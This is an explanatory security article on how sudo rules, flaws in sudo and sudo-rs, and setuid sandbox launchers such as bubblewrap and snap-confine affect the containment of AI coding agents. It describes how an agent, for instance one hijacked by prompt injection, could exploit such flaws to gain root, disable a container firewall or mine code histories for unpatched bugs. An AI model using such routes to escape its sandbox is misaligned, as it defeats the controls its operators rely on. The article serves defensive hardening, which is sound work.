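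The search path needs particular care because a script run as root may call other programs by their short names. Depending on its settings, sudo may keep the caller's path. An administrator can instead set a fixed path with secure_path, which should contain only folders that the agent cannot write to.

A rule can also include the SETENV tag, which lets the caller set environment variables for the program and bypass these restrictions. According to the manual, only trusted users should have this permission. A rule that allows all commands grants it automatically unless the rule includes the NOSETENV tag.

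### What other programs does it call?

Sudo checks the program that the caller asked for. Once that program is running, it "is free to do whatever it pleases", according to the sudo manual, including starting other programs as root. Many editors, file viewers and mail programs let their users open a shell, so a rule that permits one of them to run as root may in effect let the caller run any command as root.

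Sudo has two features that limit which other programs a permitted program can start. Noexec stops it from starting any, which suits a file viewer but not a typical firewall script, which works by calling the system's firewall tools. Intercept checks each further program against the sudo rules before letting it start, but some programs don't work properly under it. It also cannot control commands built into a shell, or stop someone in a root shell from reading and changing sensitive files.

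For editing a protected file, sudo's sudoedit command is better than running an editor as root. The user edits a temporary copy with ordinary rights, and sudo then updates the original. Sudoedit is still unsuitable for files in a folder the user can write to, because the user might replace the file with a link to a different one. Recent versions of sudo refuse to edit files in such folders by default.

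Every program that a script calls must meet the same conditions as the script. If a firewall script belongs to root but calls a helper in the project folder, the agent can change the helper and have its own code run as root. A reviewer therefore has to check that only root can change each program the script calls, directly or through another program, and repeat the check whenever the script changes.

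### Other rules and time limits

An account may have more than one sudo rule. Sudo reads its main file and often a folder of additional files, where software packages can add their own rules. When several rules match a request, the last one applies, even if an earlier one is more specific. A carefully written rule for a firewall script does not limit an agent whose account can also use a broad rule written for the developer.

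Excluding specific commands from a broad sudo rule rarely works. An administrator might allow every command except shells, but a user can give a shell a different name, and sudo will no longer block it. The manual describes such exclusions as "advisory at best".

Sudo rules can have start and end dates, so an administrator could let one expire after set-up. This would work for a container that needs set-up only once, but Anthropic's container runs its firewall script at every start, so the rule would have to stay valid for as long as anyone used the container.

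By default, an agent whose account has any passwordless sudo rule on a machine can list its sudo permissions there without a password, so it doesn't have to guess which rules apply to it. But sudo also logs both successful and refused attempts to run commands by default, so an administrator who keeps the logs where the agent can't alter them has a record of what it tried.

A narrow rule can meet all these conditions, and many administrators have written rules that do. But someone has to check each rule, and a later change to a script, a folder's permissions or an unrelated package can make a safe rule unsafe. No sudo rule is needed if a process outside the container can do the privileged job before the agent starts, as in Bolin's change.

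### The case for sudo: installing packages

Developers often find mid-task that they need another database client, compiler or system library. Installing one through a Linux package manager normally requires root. An agent that needs one but lacks sudo has to stop and ask, which defeats much of the purpose of letting it work unattended.

Setting up the sandbox in advance removes some of this need for sudo. Package managers for programming languages can usually install into a folder that belongs to the user. Anthropic's example container is set up so that the node user can install JavaScript packages globally without sudo. Avoiding sudo is harder for system packages. A rule that permits only the system's package manager is in practice close to unrestricted sudo, because packages can contain installation scripts that the package manager runs as root.

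GitLab used to ban sudo completely in its workspaces, which are development environments that run on a company's servers instead of a developer's laptop. According to *Workspaces ADR 016*, GitLab's record of the decision to lift the ban, developers often need sudo to install and configure software while they work. Workspaces are meant to replace local development environments, and they would do so poorly without sudo.

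GitLab's solution was to make root in a workspace less powerful. Workspaces run on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. GitLab chose to support Sysbox, which isolates containers more strongly than the usual software, Kata Containers, which runs them in small virtual machines, and user namespaces, which make a workspace's root an ordinary user outside it. At the time, Kubernetes left user namespaces off by default, and many customers of managed Kubernetes services couldn't turn them on.

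This made GitLab dependent on other organisations' software. It accepted the dependence because building its own system would have taken an enormous investment, and customers would still have had to configure it. GitLab also considered KubeVirt, another way to run virtual machines on Kubernetes, but rejected it because it didn't fit the way GitLab connects to Kubernetes.

GitLab was thinking of human developers, but its reasoning about protecting the host and other people's workspaces also applies to agents. An agent with root in a well-isolated workspace can install any software there without gaining root on the server. It can also change anything inside the workspace, including any firewall installed there. A team that follows GitLab's approach should therefore enforce network limits from outside the workspace.

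GitHub makes a similar trade-off on its hosted runners, the machines that build and test customers' code. Jobs there can use sudo without a password, which is convenient because many begin by installing software. GitHub gives each job a fresh virtual machine and discards it afterwards, so a job that damages the system doesn't affect the next one. But StepSecurity's *Run your job without sudo access*, part of the documentation for a product that can disable sudo on runners, points out that a compromised build tool or dependency can use sudo to install attack tools. Discarding the machine doesn't recover a password that such a tool has already sent elsewhere.

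GitHub's advice is stricter for developers' own workspaces. *Securing developer workspace* recommends running containers as ordinary users with restricted capabilities, to limit the damage if something goes wrong. A workspace usually lasts much longer than a build job and may contain unfinished work and saved credentials.

OpenAI's hosted version of Codex avoids the choice by separating installation from the agent's work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a set-up phase runs first, with network access to install the software the developer specified. The agent then starts, offline by default, after any secrets used in the set-up have been removed. But somebody has to know in advance what the agent will need. If it turns out to need another system package, the developer may have to add it to the set-up and start again.

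## What have flaws in sudo itself shown?

A sudo rule limits an agent only if sudo enforces it correctly. Sudo runs as root no matter who starts it, and researchers have repeatedly found errors in it that let ordinary users become root. Some of these errors are exploitable only by users who have a certain kind of sudo rule, so an administrator can avoid them by writing rules carefully. Others are exploitable from any account on a machine that has sudo, even if the account has no sudo rule.

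These flaws are local, so an attacker must already be able to run commands on the machine to exploit them. The developers of sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo, explain in their *Frequently Asked Questions* that attackers usually get that far through some other program, such as a vulnerable web server, and then use an outdated sudo to become root. A coding agent runs commands as part of its job, so an attacker who controls one through prompt injection doesn't need a vulnerable web server.

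Each flaw has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter catalogue of flaws that it has evidence attackers have used.

| Flaw | Who could use it | Affected sudo versions | Fix | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-3156 | Any local user | 1.7.7–1.7.10p9, 1.8.2–1.8.31p2 and 1.9.0–1.9.5p1 | 1.8.32 and 1.9.5p2 | Yes |
| CVE-2025-32463 | Any local user | 1.9.14–1.9.17 | 1.9.17p1 | Yes |
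| CVE-2026-35535 | Any local user, under unusual conditions | Up to 1.9.17p2; sources differ on the first | Source-code change of November 2025 | None that CISA had recorded in April 2026 |
| CVE-2025-32462 | A user with a rule meant for another machine | 1.8.8–1.9.17 | 1.9.17p1 | Not in CISA's alert of September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-82474 | A user limited to specific commands by intercept mode | Up to 1.9.17p2 | Source-code change | None on record in late November 2026 |

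### Flaws open to any local user

In January 2021, the security company Qualys published CVE-2021-3156, a buffer overflow in sudo that it named Baron Samedit. Any local user could exploit it without a password, even if they weren't listed in sudoers, the file that holds sudo's rules, according to the project's official advisory, *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping*. Qualys' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021) adds that the flaw was exploitable in sudo's default configuration.

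The flaw was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program goes past the end of the memory it has set aside for some data. When sudo runs a command through a shell, it puts a backslash in front of each special character, then removes the backslashes before it checks the rules. The code that removed them could run past the end of the text if the text contained a backslash that sudo hadn't added. This could happen only because a separate mistake in how sudo read its options let a user skip the step that adds backslashes and still reach the step that removes them.

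Qualys' *Baron Samedit* (2021) dates the error to July 2011, so it lasted almost ten years in a program that nearly every Linux machine has. The sudo-rs developers point out that someone may have found it earlier without disclosing it. Attackers used it after publication. CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 6 April 2022, according to *CVE-2021-3156*, a web page that reproduces the entry.

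CVE-2025-32463, a flaw in sudo's chroot option, involved no memory error. The option lets a permitted user run a command with a folder of their choice standing in for the top of the file system. Miller (2025), sudo's maintainer, explains in *CVE-2025-32463* that from version 1.9.14, sudo used the chosen folder while still checking whether its rules allowed the request. A user could therefore make sudo load code from that folder and run it as root.

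Rich Mirch of the security company Stratascale found the flaw. In *Vulnerability advisory* (2025), he stresses that a user needed no sudo rule to exploit it. The attack worked on systems that support a standard file for configuring how programs look up names. Miller undid the change on 30 June 2025 and marked the whole chroot feature for removal, because it is "error-prone" and few people seem to use it.

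The error had been in sudo for about two years. MITRE's *CVE-2025-32463* rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. CISA (2025) added it to the catalogue of exploited flaws on 29 September, three months after the fix, and SecurityWeek knew of no earlier reports of attacks. CISA's listings concern attackers in general and don't show that a coding agent has used either flaw.

Both cases show the limits of careful rule-writing. Suppose an agent's account in a container has only one sudo rule, for a firewall script that meets every condition for a safe rule. If sudo itself were vulnerable, the agent could still have become root in the container and switched off the firewall. Deleting the rule wouldn't have prevented this, but removing sudo from the container would have. Bolin made that change for Codex in 2025.

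The no_new_privs flag also protects against such flaws, because sudo then starts without root privileges and exploiting a bug in it does not grant them. This protection covers commands run in a bubblewrap sandbox, but not those the agent runs outside it.

### Flaws that need a particular rule

Mirch also found CVE-2025-32462, which Miller fixed in the same release. A sudo rule can name the machines on which it applies, and organisations with many machines often copy one sudoers file to all of them. Sudo's host option lets users look up their rights on another machine. According to Miller (2025), in *CVE-2025-32462*, sudo mistakenly also accepted the option when a user ran a command, and then applied the other machine's rules.

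If a test server and a production server shared a sudoers file, a developer with full sudo rights on the test server and none on the production server could therefore have had full rights on both, and so could the developer's agent. Stratascale (2025) demonstrated the flaw with a rule meant for a machine that builds and tests code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32462* identifies shared sudoers files as the main concern, along with rules that machines fetch from a central directory. A rule that applies to all machines, or only to the current one, gives the user nothing extra, so the flaw is largely irrelevant in a container with its own short sudoers file.

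The error lasted almost twelve years, from version 1.8.8 in 2013 to the fix in June 2025. Mirch reported it on 1 April 2025, and Miller proposed a patch five days later. Security Affairs' *Critical Sudo bugs expose major Linux distros to local root exploits* gives its severity as only 2.8, although exploiting it can give full root access. A low score is reasonable as an average over all machines with sudo, but the risk is higher for an organisation whose shared file makes the error exploitable.

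CVE-2026-82474 is a flaw in intercept, the sudo feature that checks each further program a permitted command tries to start. According to the official record, VulnCheck's *Sudo through 1.9.17p2 Intercept Policy Bypass via execveat* (2026), one form of intercept missed programs started through execveat, a less common way for one Linux program to start another. A user with permission to run specific commands could therefore start a forbidden program without sudo logging it. The record doesn't give the first affected version, but the flaw can't be older than intercept itself.

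The flaw affects users whose administrators tried to limit what they can run through sudo. A user who may run anything as root gains nothing from it, and a user with no sudo rule can't reach it. An administrator who lets an agent run a program that can open a shell, and relies on sudo's intercept feature to contain it, is relying on sudo to cover every way to start a program.

Experts disagree widely about how serious this flaw is. VulnCheck, which assigned its CVE number, scores it 8.5 on the newest version of the severity scale and 7.8 on an older one. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-82474* (2026) gives it 4.4. Debian's *CVE-2026-82474* calls the security impact "negligible" and lists Debian's packages as unfixed. They may disagree partly because they expected different levels of protection from intercept, since the sudo manual already warns that it can't control commands built into a shell. The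 flaw became public on 20 March 2026 but had no CVE number until 29 August. OffSeq's tracker entry, *CVE-2026-82474*, recorded no attacks as of 28 November, although people had published code that demonstrates the flaw.

### An error that an AI tool found first

In late 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers examined sudo with the company ZeroPath's AI tool for finding flaws in source code. His reports led to 36 fixes. One, dated 8 November 2025, corrected the error that was later assigned CVE-2026-35535.

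Sudo can email the administrator when something unusual happens, such as when it can't read its rules. It is supposed to drop root privileges before starting the separate mail program that sends the email. But if that failed, it started the mail program as root. Miller's fix makes any such failure fatal. It also makes sudo drop root's group memberships, which it had previously kept even when it successfully dropped its other root privileges.

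An ordinary user normally can't make that step fail, so the missing check could easily have passed for untidy programming. Then researchers at Qualys found CrackArmor, a set of flaws in the Linux security component AppArmor that let an ordinary user make it fail. They remembered sudo's emails from their work on Baron Samedit, and a 2002 flaw involving sudo and Postfix, a mail program that can be made to run a user's commands if it starts as root with settings the user controls. They combined these with CrackArmor to gain root on Ubuntu 24.04 from an ordinary account with no sudo rule.

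Qualys was writing to Miller about its discovery when it noticed that he had fixed the error four months earlier and credited the "ZeroPath AI Security Engineer". The Debian developer Salvatore Bonaccorso reproduces Qualys' account in *Multiple vulnerabilities in AppArmor* (2026). Qualys found the error independently, which is good evidence that ZeroPath's tool had found a real flaw. The tool identified a missing check, and Qualys went further by working out the circumstances in which it mattered, using knowledge of two other programs and a new flaw in one of them.

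ZeroPath describes this as the first of its sudo findings to appear in "a real attack chain", though the chain was a demonstration by researchers. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026) reports that CISA recorded no exploitation when the CVE number came out on 3 April 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-35535* rates the flaw 7.4 and explains that the step doesn't fail in a default installation. Ubuntu no longer installs Postfix by default either.

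ZeroPath acknowledges that some of the other 35 fixes were for small problems. About half of the full list concerns sudo's optional log server, and many entries on the list are memory leaks or crashes. At least two errors were in code that was never released. A more serious error was in how the log server built file names from information sent by other machines. In some configurations, someone on the network could have used it to run code as root, but no mainstream Linux distribution turns the log server on by default.

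Sources disagree about the age of the mail error. ZeroPath traces it to version 1.9.4, which predates the Baron Samedit fix of January 2021, so the error would have lasted nearly five years. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026) lists releases from 2020 and earlier as unaffected, which is consistent with ZeroPath's account. But the GCVE record includes Red Hat fixes for packages based on sudo 1.8, so either the error is older than ZeroPath thinks or Red Hat had copied newer code into its older packages.

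The delay before users received the fix matters more in practice. Ubuntu's *USN-8092-1* (2026) announced corrected packages on 12 March 2026, the day Qualys published its findings. For the previous four months, sudo's public code history had contained the correction and a note explaining it, while fully updated Ubuntu machines still had the error. Attackers have long read code histories to find flaws that users haven't patched yet, and an agent with internet access can read them too.

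### What would a memory-safe sudo prevent?

The most ambitious response to sudo's flaws is to replace it with sudo-rs, a version written in Rust. Rust checks how a program uses memory, partly at build time and partly while the program runs, whereas C, the language of the original, leaves most of that checking to the programmer. The non-profit Trifecta Tech Foundation owns and maintains sudo-rs.

Sudo-rs is also much smaller. Its developers count about 15,000 lines of code, excluding tests, compared with more than 180,000 lines of C in the original. Fewer than 350 lines of sudo-rs use Rust's "unsafe" mode, which suspends some of the checks and which sudo-rs needs to call the operating system. The developers left out rarely used features, reasoning that errors can remain for years in code that hardly ever runs.

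Rust is designed to prevent errors like Baron Samedit. The other four flaws were logic errors, which a Rust program can contain as easily as a C program can. A line-by-line translation of sudo into Rust could still have looked in the caller's folder too early or applied another machine's rules.

Sudo-rs was not affected by either of the 2025 flaws, but its developers attribute this to its smaller set of features. It also avoids the mail error because they decided that it should never send email. Rust makes it harder to overlook a failed operation, which might have helped with the mail error, but a programmer can still choose to continue after a failure. Memory safety wouldn't have closed the gap in intercept, because any program that offers such a check, in any language, has to cover every way of starting another program.

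Sudo-rs leaves out some useful features. As of version 0.2.11, it couldn't match commands with regular expressions, so an administrator would have to restrict an agent's arguments in some other way. It also can't read rules from a central LDAP directory, which some large organisations use.

### Flaws in sudo-rs

The security company Radically Open Security audited sudo-rs in 2023 and 2025. The first audit found that an account name containing certain characters could make sudo-rs damage files elsewhere on the system. According to GitHub's *GHSA-2r3c-m6v7-9354* (2023), original sudo had the same problem. The second audit found nothing new. The developers wrote in the documentation for version 0.2.11 that nobody had yet found a memory-safety flaw in sudo-rs.

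People have continued to find other kinds of flaws, including two made public in May 2025 that revealed information. Intruder's *CVE-2025-46717* (2025) describes how users with few or no sudo rights could learn whether a file existed in a folder they couldn't open. Intruder's *CVE-2025-46718* (2025) describes how a user whose rule allowed only one command could list other users' sudo rights. An agent with such a rule could do the same and might use the list to work out which account is worth taking over. Version 0.2.6 fixed both flaws.

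Ubuntu's *USN-7867-1* (November 2025) covers two more flaws, both in sudo-rs. The first could reveal part of a password if the user stopped typing and the prompt timed out. The second affected machines where users type the password of root or the target account instead of their own. Sudo-rs recorded the wrong account as authenticated, and GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Sudo-Rs package* explains that a later request in the same terminal might then skip the password check. Version 0.2.10 fixed this by recording the correct account.

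The most serious flaw, which became public on 31 August 2026, was in sudo-rs's version of sudoedit, the command for editing protected files. FreeBSD's *sudoedit could circumvent /etc/sudoers restrictions* (2026) reports that users with permission to edit only certain files could place files in any folder, including the one from which sudo reads additional rules, and so give themselves full root rights. Version 0.2.15 fixed the flaw, which had been present since 0.2.8. Users with unrestricted sudoedit rights, or with none, gained nothing from it.

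As with the gap in intercept, the risk was to machines whose administrators had used fine-grained rules. Broad rules are no safer, because they grant the same rights even when sudo has no flaw. But a narrow rule depends on more of sudo's code than a refusal does, so an agent's account is safer without one it doesn't need.

The sudo-rs developers also discuss run0, a tool that avoids the setuid bit by passing the user's request to systemd, the service manager that already runs as root on most Linux machines. Having written a setuid program themselves, they see advantages in this approach. But they note that systemd is written in C and that its permission rules are small JavaScript programs, which they consider harder to write correctly than sudo's rules. In an agent's sandbox, no_new_privs stops sudo from gaining root privileges but does not restrict a service that is already running, such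 as systemd, so the sandbox has to block access to systemd separately.

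## What happens when the sandbox program itself runs as root?

A sandbox launcher, the program that builds a sandbox and starts a command inside it, can be a setuid program like sudo. If it runs as root, a bug in it can give root access to the users and programs it was supposed to restrict. Bubblewrap, the launcher that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, could run this way until August 2026, when its developers removed the option. By then, researchers had found three flaws that let an ordinary user gain root through it.

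### Why launchers needed root

Without root privileges, a launcher can build the sandbox's file tree only inside a user namespace. Several Linux distributions used to disable user namespaces for ordinary users, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and Debian 8, according to the bubblewrap project's introduction. On those systems, a launcher needed root privileges, which it got through the setuid bit.

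The distributions were cautious because user namespaces let ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could reach before, and some of that code has had flaws. The introduction cites CVE-2016-3135, a kernel flaw that let users gain root through user namespaces. It involved the packet filter, which bubblewrap never let its users control. A setuid launcher could therefore offer only the few namespace features that a sandbox needs.

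Some experts considered it safer to run the sandbox program as root. Alexander Larsson, who created Flatpak, a tool for distributing and sandboxing Linux desktop applications, wrote in 2017 that a setuid helper was in many ways "actually *safer*". A user called kfm (2018) quoted him in *sys-apps/bubblewrap should support the setuid priv-mode*, which asked the Gentoo distribution to offer a setuid version of bubblewrap. Gentoo added one within a month and made it the default.

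### Taking instructions from the user

A setuid sandbox launcher needs far more instructions from its caller than the setuid program for changing passwords does. These include which folders to show, where to attach them and which ones to make writable. The launcher carries them out as root for a user who doesn't have root's rights, so it is always at risk of becoming a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into misusing its rights for someone else.

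The bubblewrap security policy required that a malicious local user be able to do nothing with setuid bubblewrap that they couldn't do on a kernel with user namespaces open to everyone. This standard is demanding because it covers every combination of instructions a user might give.

To limit the risk, Bubblewrap's developers kept the program small, at about 4,500 lines of C in version 0.11.0. It kept only a few of root's capabilities, such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and opened files as the user who had started it, so that user couldn't use it to open a file that only root may read.

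The developers also split the set-up work between two parts of the program. An unprivileged part did most of it and sent requests to a small privileged part, which performed the operations that needed root. This limits the damage from a mistake in the unprivileged part, but only as long as the user can't take control of that part and send their own requests.

Such a takeover is possible because Linux lets one process trace another, which means attaching to it, as a debugger does, to read its memory and control what it does. Users can normally trace their own programs, but the kernel blocks them from tracing setuid programs, since anyone could otherwise attach to the password program and take over its root rights. All three of bubblewrap's root flaws involved a gap in this protection.

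### Three flaws in ten years

When bubblewrap's developers released version 0.1.0, they acknowledged that it had not yet had "a serious formal security review". Sebastian Krahmer found the first root flaw, CVE-2016-8659, soon afterwards. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-8659* (2017), bubblewrap set a flag that could let a local user attach to its process and send commands to the privileged part. Ubuntu rates the flaw's severity at 7.0 out of 10.

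Version 0.1.3 fixed the flaw by setting the flag only where bubblewrap needed it. The bubblewrap release notes list CentOS 7, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, Debian's stable release and Arch among the affected systems. Fedora 24 wasn't affected because it let ordinary users create user namespaces, so its bubblewrap didn't need extra rights. The notes still describe setuid bubblewrap as a sensible option for systems whose maintainers didn't want to allow that.

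The second flaw, CVE-2020-5291, affected only machines that had setuid bubblewrap and also let ordinary users create user namespaces. Either setting was reasonable alone, but together they let a user keep bubblewrap running as root while it could still be traced. An administrator could easily end up with both by later turning on user namespaces, which made the setuid bit unnecessary, and forgetting to remove the bit. NVD's *CVE-2020-5291* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists four affected set-ups, each of which required changing a default. Bubblewrap 0.4.1 fixed the flaw.

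François Diakhate reported the third, CVE-2026-41163, which was much like the first. In versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1, a user could trace the unprivileged part of the set-up and use it to request privileged operations. Simon McVittie, who works on bubblewrap and packages it for Debian, explains in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (2026) that the most important of these was creating an overlay mount, which combines the contents of several folders into one. Setuid bubblewrap otherwise forbids this. On 25 April 2026, McVittie announced the fix, version 0.11.2, which stopped users from tracing the unprivileged part in setuid mode.

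Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41163* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.0 on one scale and 8.7 on a newer one. The higher score is probably a mistake, because it is calculated for an attacker who comes in over a network and needs no account, whereas this flaw requires someone who can already run programs on the machine.

This program had closely related errors ten years apart, even though it is small and its developers knew the danger. They fixed the tracing problem in 2016, but a later version reintroduced it, which shows why every change to a setuid program has to keep it safe.

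### Why most installations were safe

Most Linux distributions install bubblewrap without setuid, so CVE-2026-41163 did not affect them. Debian stopped using setuid in version 11, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux stopped in version 8. The two older flaws also mattered only where bubblewrap had extra privileges, but that was more common at the time. Debian 10, for example, normally installed it with setuid.

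In 2026 the exceptions were mostly deliberate. Arch offers a separate setuid package for people who use its optional hardened kernel. Gentoo's package was vulnerable if built with the setuid option, and Gentoo's 14 August advisory, *Bubblewrap* (2026), warned those users that an attacker could gain root. On any other distribution, an administrator might have added the setuid bit by hand. McVittie (2026) notes in the Debian package's change log that the version in Debian 13.4 would be vulnerable after such a change, which an administrator would most likely have made when turning off user namespaces.

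Developers therefore couldn't determine from the version number alone whether their machines were at risk. Someone running Codex on an ordinary Debian 13 laptop in early April had an affected version of bubblewrap, but an attacker couldn't have used it to gain root. NVD's *CVE-2026-41163* lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 as unaffected.

Where bubblewrap was setuid, the danger came mainly from programs outside the sandbox. A command that bubblewrap had confined couldn't gain root by starting a second copy, because bubblewrap sets no_new_privs. But a command that the agent ran outside the sandbox could start a copy that ran with full root rights, and so could any other user. An administrator who made bubblewrap setuid to confine one agent therefore gave every ordinary account a new way to attack the system.

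### The end of setuid mode

Version 0.11.2 fixed the April flaw and began to phase out setuid mode. By default, this version refuses to run if it is setuid, though that can be changed when building it. The bubblewrap release notes recommend the default because its users can ignore any later flaw that affects only setuid mode. McVittie (2026) told Debian users in a notice of 12 May that the new package would refuse to run as setuid.

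Bubblewrap 0.12.0, released in late August, removed the setuid option. According to the release notes, this was because other changes in that version had made setuid difficult to support and because practically all modern distributions now allow user namespaces to some extent.

McVittie (2026), in *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NNP_ON_EXEC*, a discussion on a Linux security mailing list, gives a fuller explanation. Setuid had been a necessary workaround when bubblewrap was new, but the maintainers had come to see the risk of root flaws as "unacceptably high". McVittie describes an implicit contract in which, if a system's administrators make a program setuid, its developers must ensure that it can't create an insecure situation, whatever its caller does. Bubblewrap's maintainers no longer wanted that responsibility.

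Setuid mode also lacked some features that applications rely on. For example, an earlier edition of Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* says that the Flatpak version of the Chromium web browser doesn't work with setuid bubblewrap.

Removing the mode means that bubblewrap no longer works at all on machines where administrators block user namespaces. The current edition of Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* calls this setting "a trade-off between different security risks". Blocking user namespaces makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but it also prevents bubblewrap and web browsers from building their sandboxes.

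### A flaw that didn't need setuid

Version 0.12.0 also fixed a different kind of flaw, later numbered CVE-2026-87766, which affected all earlier versions whether or not they were setuid. While bubblewrap builds a sandbox, it can reach both the real file system and the new one. If an attacker had put a link in a folder where bubblewrap was creating a file, the link could make bubblewrap create the file on the real file system instead.

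In *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, McVittie (2026) writes that such a file belongs to the user who launched bubblewrap, who is generally not root. The error occurs before anything runs in the sandbox, so a command already running there can't use it to escape. According to the advisory, Flatpak is affected if someone installs a malicious application, and similar frameworks may be too.

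It doesn't mention coding agents. Their sandboxes usually include a project folder, which may contain files a stranger wrote, so the risk depends on whether the agent's software has bubblewrap create anything there. A file in the wrong place could still do harm, because many programs read their settings from the user's folders. But the attacker would have only the developer's rights and would need a separate flaw to become root.

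| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Did bubblewrap need extra rights? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-8659 | Before 0.1.3 | 0.1.3 | Yes, setuid or added capabilities | Root |
| CVE-2020-5291 | Before 0.4.1 | 0.4.1 | Yes, setuid, with user namespaces also on | Root |
| CVE-2026-41163 | 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 | 0.11.2 | Yes, setuid | Root |
| CVE-2026-87766 | Before 0.12.0 | 0.12.0 | No | Files outside the sandbox, normally with the launching user's rights |

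CVE-2026-41163 isolates the effect of setuid, which comparing the two flaws of 2026 doesn't do because they involve different errors. Tracing the program could give a user root on a machine with setuid bubblewrap. If the same version had no setuid bit, the user would take control of a process that had only the user's own rights, and would gain nothing. According to the project's security policy, bubblewrap without setuid is "not a security boundary between the user and the OS". A malicious user could write a similar program that does everything bubblewrap does.

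The sandbox can still fail in that case, as the August flaw showed. How well it works also depends on the options the calling program selects. For example, a flaw found in 2017 let a Flatpak application send input to the terminal that had started it, and so run commands outside the sandbox. The bubblewrap project treats this as a flaw in Flatpak, which was responsible for choosing suitable options. By the same reasoning, the makers of a coding agent are responsible for the options it passes to bubblewrap.

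The August fix was slow to reach some users. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-87766 bubblewrap* (2026) records corrected packages for Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 from 19 October, more than seven weeks after version 0.12.0. Debian 13 got the new version as a security update, but Debian's *CVE-2026-87766* lists Debian 12 as still vulnerable because the rewrite was too large to add to its older version of bubblewrap. When the fix came out, bubblewrap's developers offered no version of it for setuid installations and advised everyone still using setuid to stop.

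### Snap-confine

A default Ubuntu Desktop installation includes a privileged sandbox launcher called snap-confine. It builds the sandbox for each application packaged as a snap, a format from Ubuntu's developer, Canonical. It runs either as a setuid program or with a set of powerful capabilities. Coding agents don't normally use snap-confine for their own sandboxes, but an agent running on Ubuntu Desktop may be able to start it.

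In March 2026, Qualys disclosed a flaw in how snap-confine interacted with systemd-tmpfiles, a service that deletes old temporary files. Snap-confine relied on a folder that the service could delete. Once the folder was deleted, a local attacker could recreate it and gain root, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3888* (2026). Ubuntu's notice about the flaw, *Snapd*, attributes it to the interaction of "two otherwise secure programs", so a review of either one alone could have missed it.

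The attacker had to wait for the deletion, which happened after the folder had gone unused for 10 days on Ubuntu 25.10 or 30 days on Ubuntu 24.04. This is one reason Qualys' *CVE-2026-3888* rates the attack as highly complex, although it still gives the flaw a severity of 7.8. The wait is good protection for a virtual machine that someone discards after one job, but much weaker protection for a laptop that a developer uses for months.

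Canonical fixed the flaw in version 2.75 of snapd, the software that includes snap-confine, and in separate updates for each Ubuntu release. Default installations of Ubuntu 16.04 to 22.04 weren't vulnerable, but Qualys recommended updating them in case an administrator had changed their settings.

Four months later, Qualys published CVE-2026-8933, another flaw in snap-confine that lets local users gain root. It came from an attempt to make the program safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ubuntu snap-confine Vulnerability Enables Local Root Access* reports that Canonical replaced the setuid bit with capabilities in July 2025. Snap-confine then ran under the ordinary user's ID but kept capabilities that were nearly as powerful as root.

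Because of the change, some temporary files that snap-confine created belonged briefly to the user before snap-confine transferred them to root, and an attacker could interfere with them during that interval. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8933* (2026) confirms that only the versions with capabilities were vulnerable and lists Ubuntu 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04 as unaffected. Qualys' *CVE-2026-8933* (2026) lists Ubuntu Desktop 24.04, 25.10 and 26.04 as affected, while Ubuntu's list also includes 22.04.

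Replacing setuid with capabilities doesn't always remove the risk. The 2016 bubblewrap flaw also affected copies that had capabilities instead of the setuid bit. Canonical's change was a reasonable step towards least privilege, but it altered an assumption about file ownership that the rest of the program depended on.

A later Ubuntu notice, *Snapd*, covers a third flaw, CVE-2026-15226, which Zygmunt Krynicki of Canonical found. It let an attacker who was already root inside a snap's sandbox become root outside it. Canonical rates its severity at 8.4, higher than either of the flaws Qualys found, but attackers needed a less common starting point, since an ordinary user would first have to become root inside a snap.

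### Firejail and Apptainer

Firejail, another Linux sandboxing program, puts more features, such as support for a desktop sound system, into a setuid program than bubblewrap did. Bubblewrap's developers argued that a small setuid program is easier to check and that such features belong in a separate program without privileges. Colin Walters, one of the developers, also objected to Firejail's method of comparing file paths with a list of permitted ones, because users can manipulate paths in so many ways.

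CVE-2022-31214, a flaw in Firejail 0.9.68, is another example of a launcher trusting its caller too much. Firejail, a setuid program, lets users join a running sandbox. An attacker could create a fake sandbox that Firejail accepted as real, then use it to gain root. The attack worked partly because no_new_privs wasn't active in the environment the attacker entered, so other setuid programs could still run with elevated privileges there. Version 0.9.70 fixed the flaw.

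Apptainer runs containers on shared research computers. In setuid mode, it let ordinary users mount disk images they had made. On some older distributions, the kernel code that reads ext4, a common image format, had an unfixed memory error. Ordinary users could reach this error through Apptainer and possibly gain root. The vulnerability, CVE-2023-30549, affected Apptainer before 1.1.0, and later versions before 1.1.8 if the setuid component was installed.

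In response, Apptainer 1.1.8 turned off such mounts by default in setuid mode. Users could still open the images without setuid, through a program that reads them with the user's own rights. A bug in that program would be much less serious than one in the kernel.

A setuid launcher protects the kernel from ordinary users if it offers only a few carefully chosen operations. The Apptainer case complicates the old argument for using such launchers, because each additional operation can expose more of the kernel, and users will ask for more as they find new uses for the program.

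### Do guides still recommend setuid bubblewrap?

Guides for coding agents don't appear to recommend making bubblewrap setuid root. The instructions for Claude Code and Codex rely on the distribution's bubblewrap package, which is usually not setuid. Where the system restricts user namespaces, a security profile that exempts bubblewrap makes setuid unnecessary and leaves the restriction in place for other programs.

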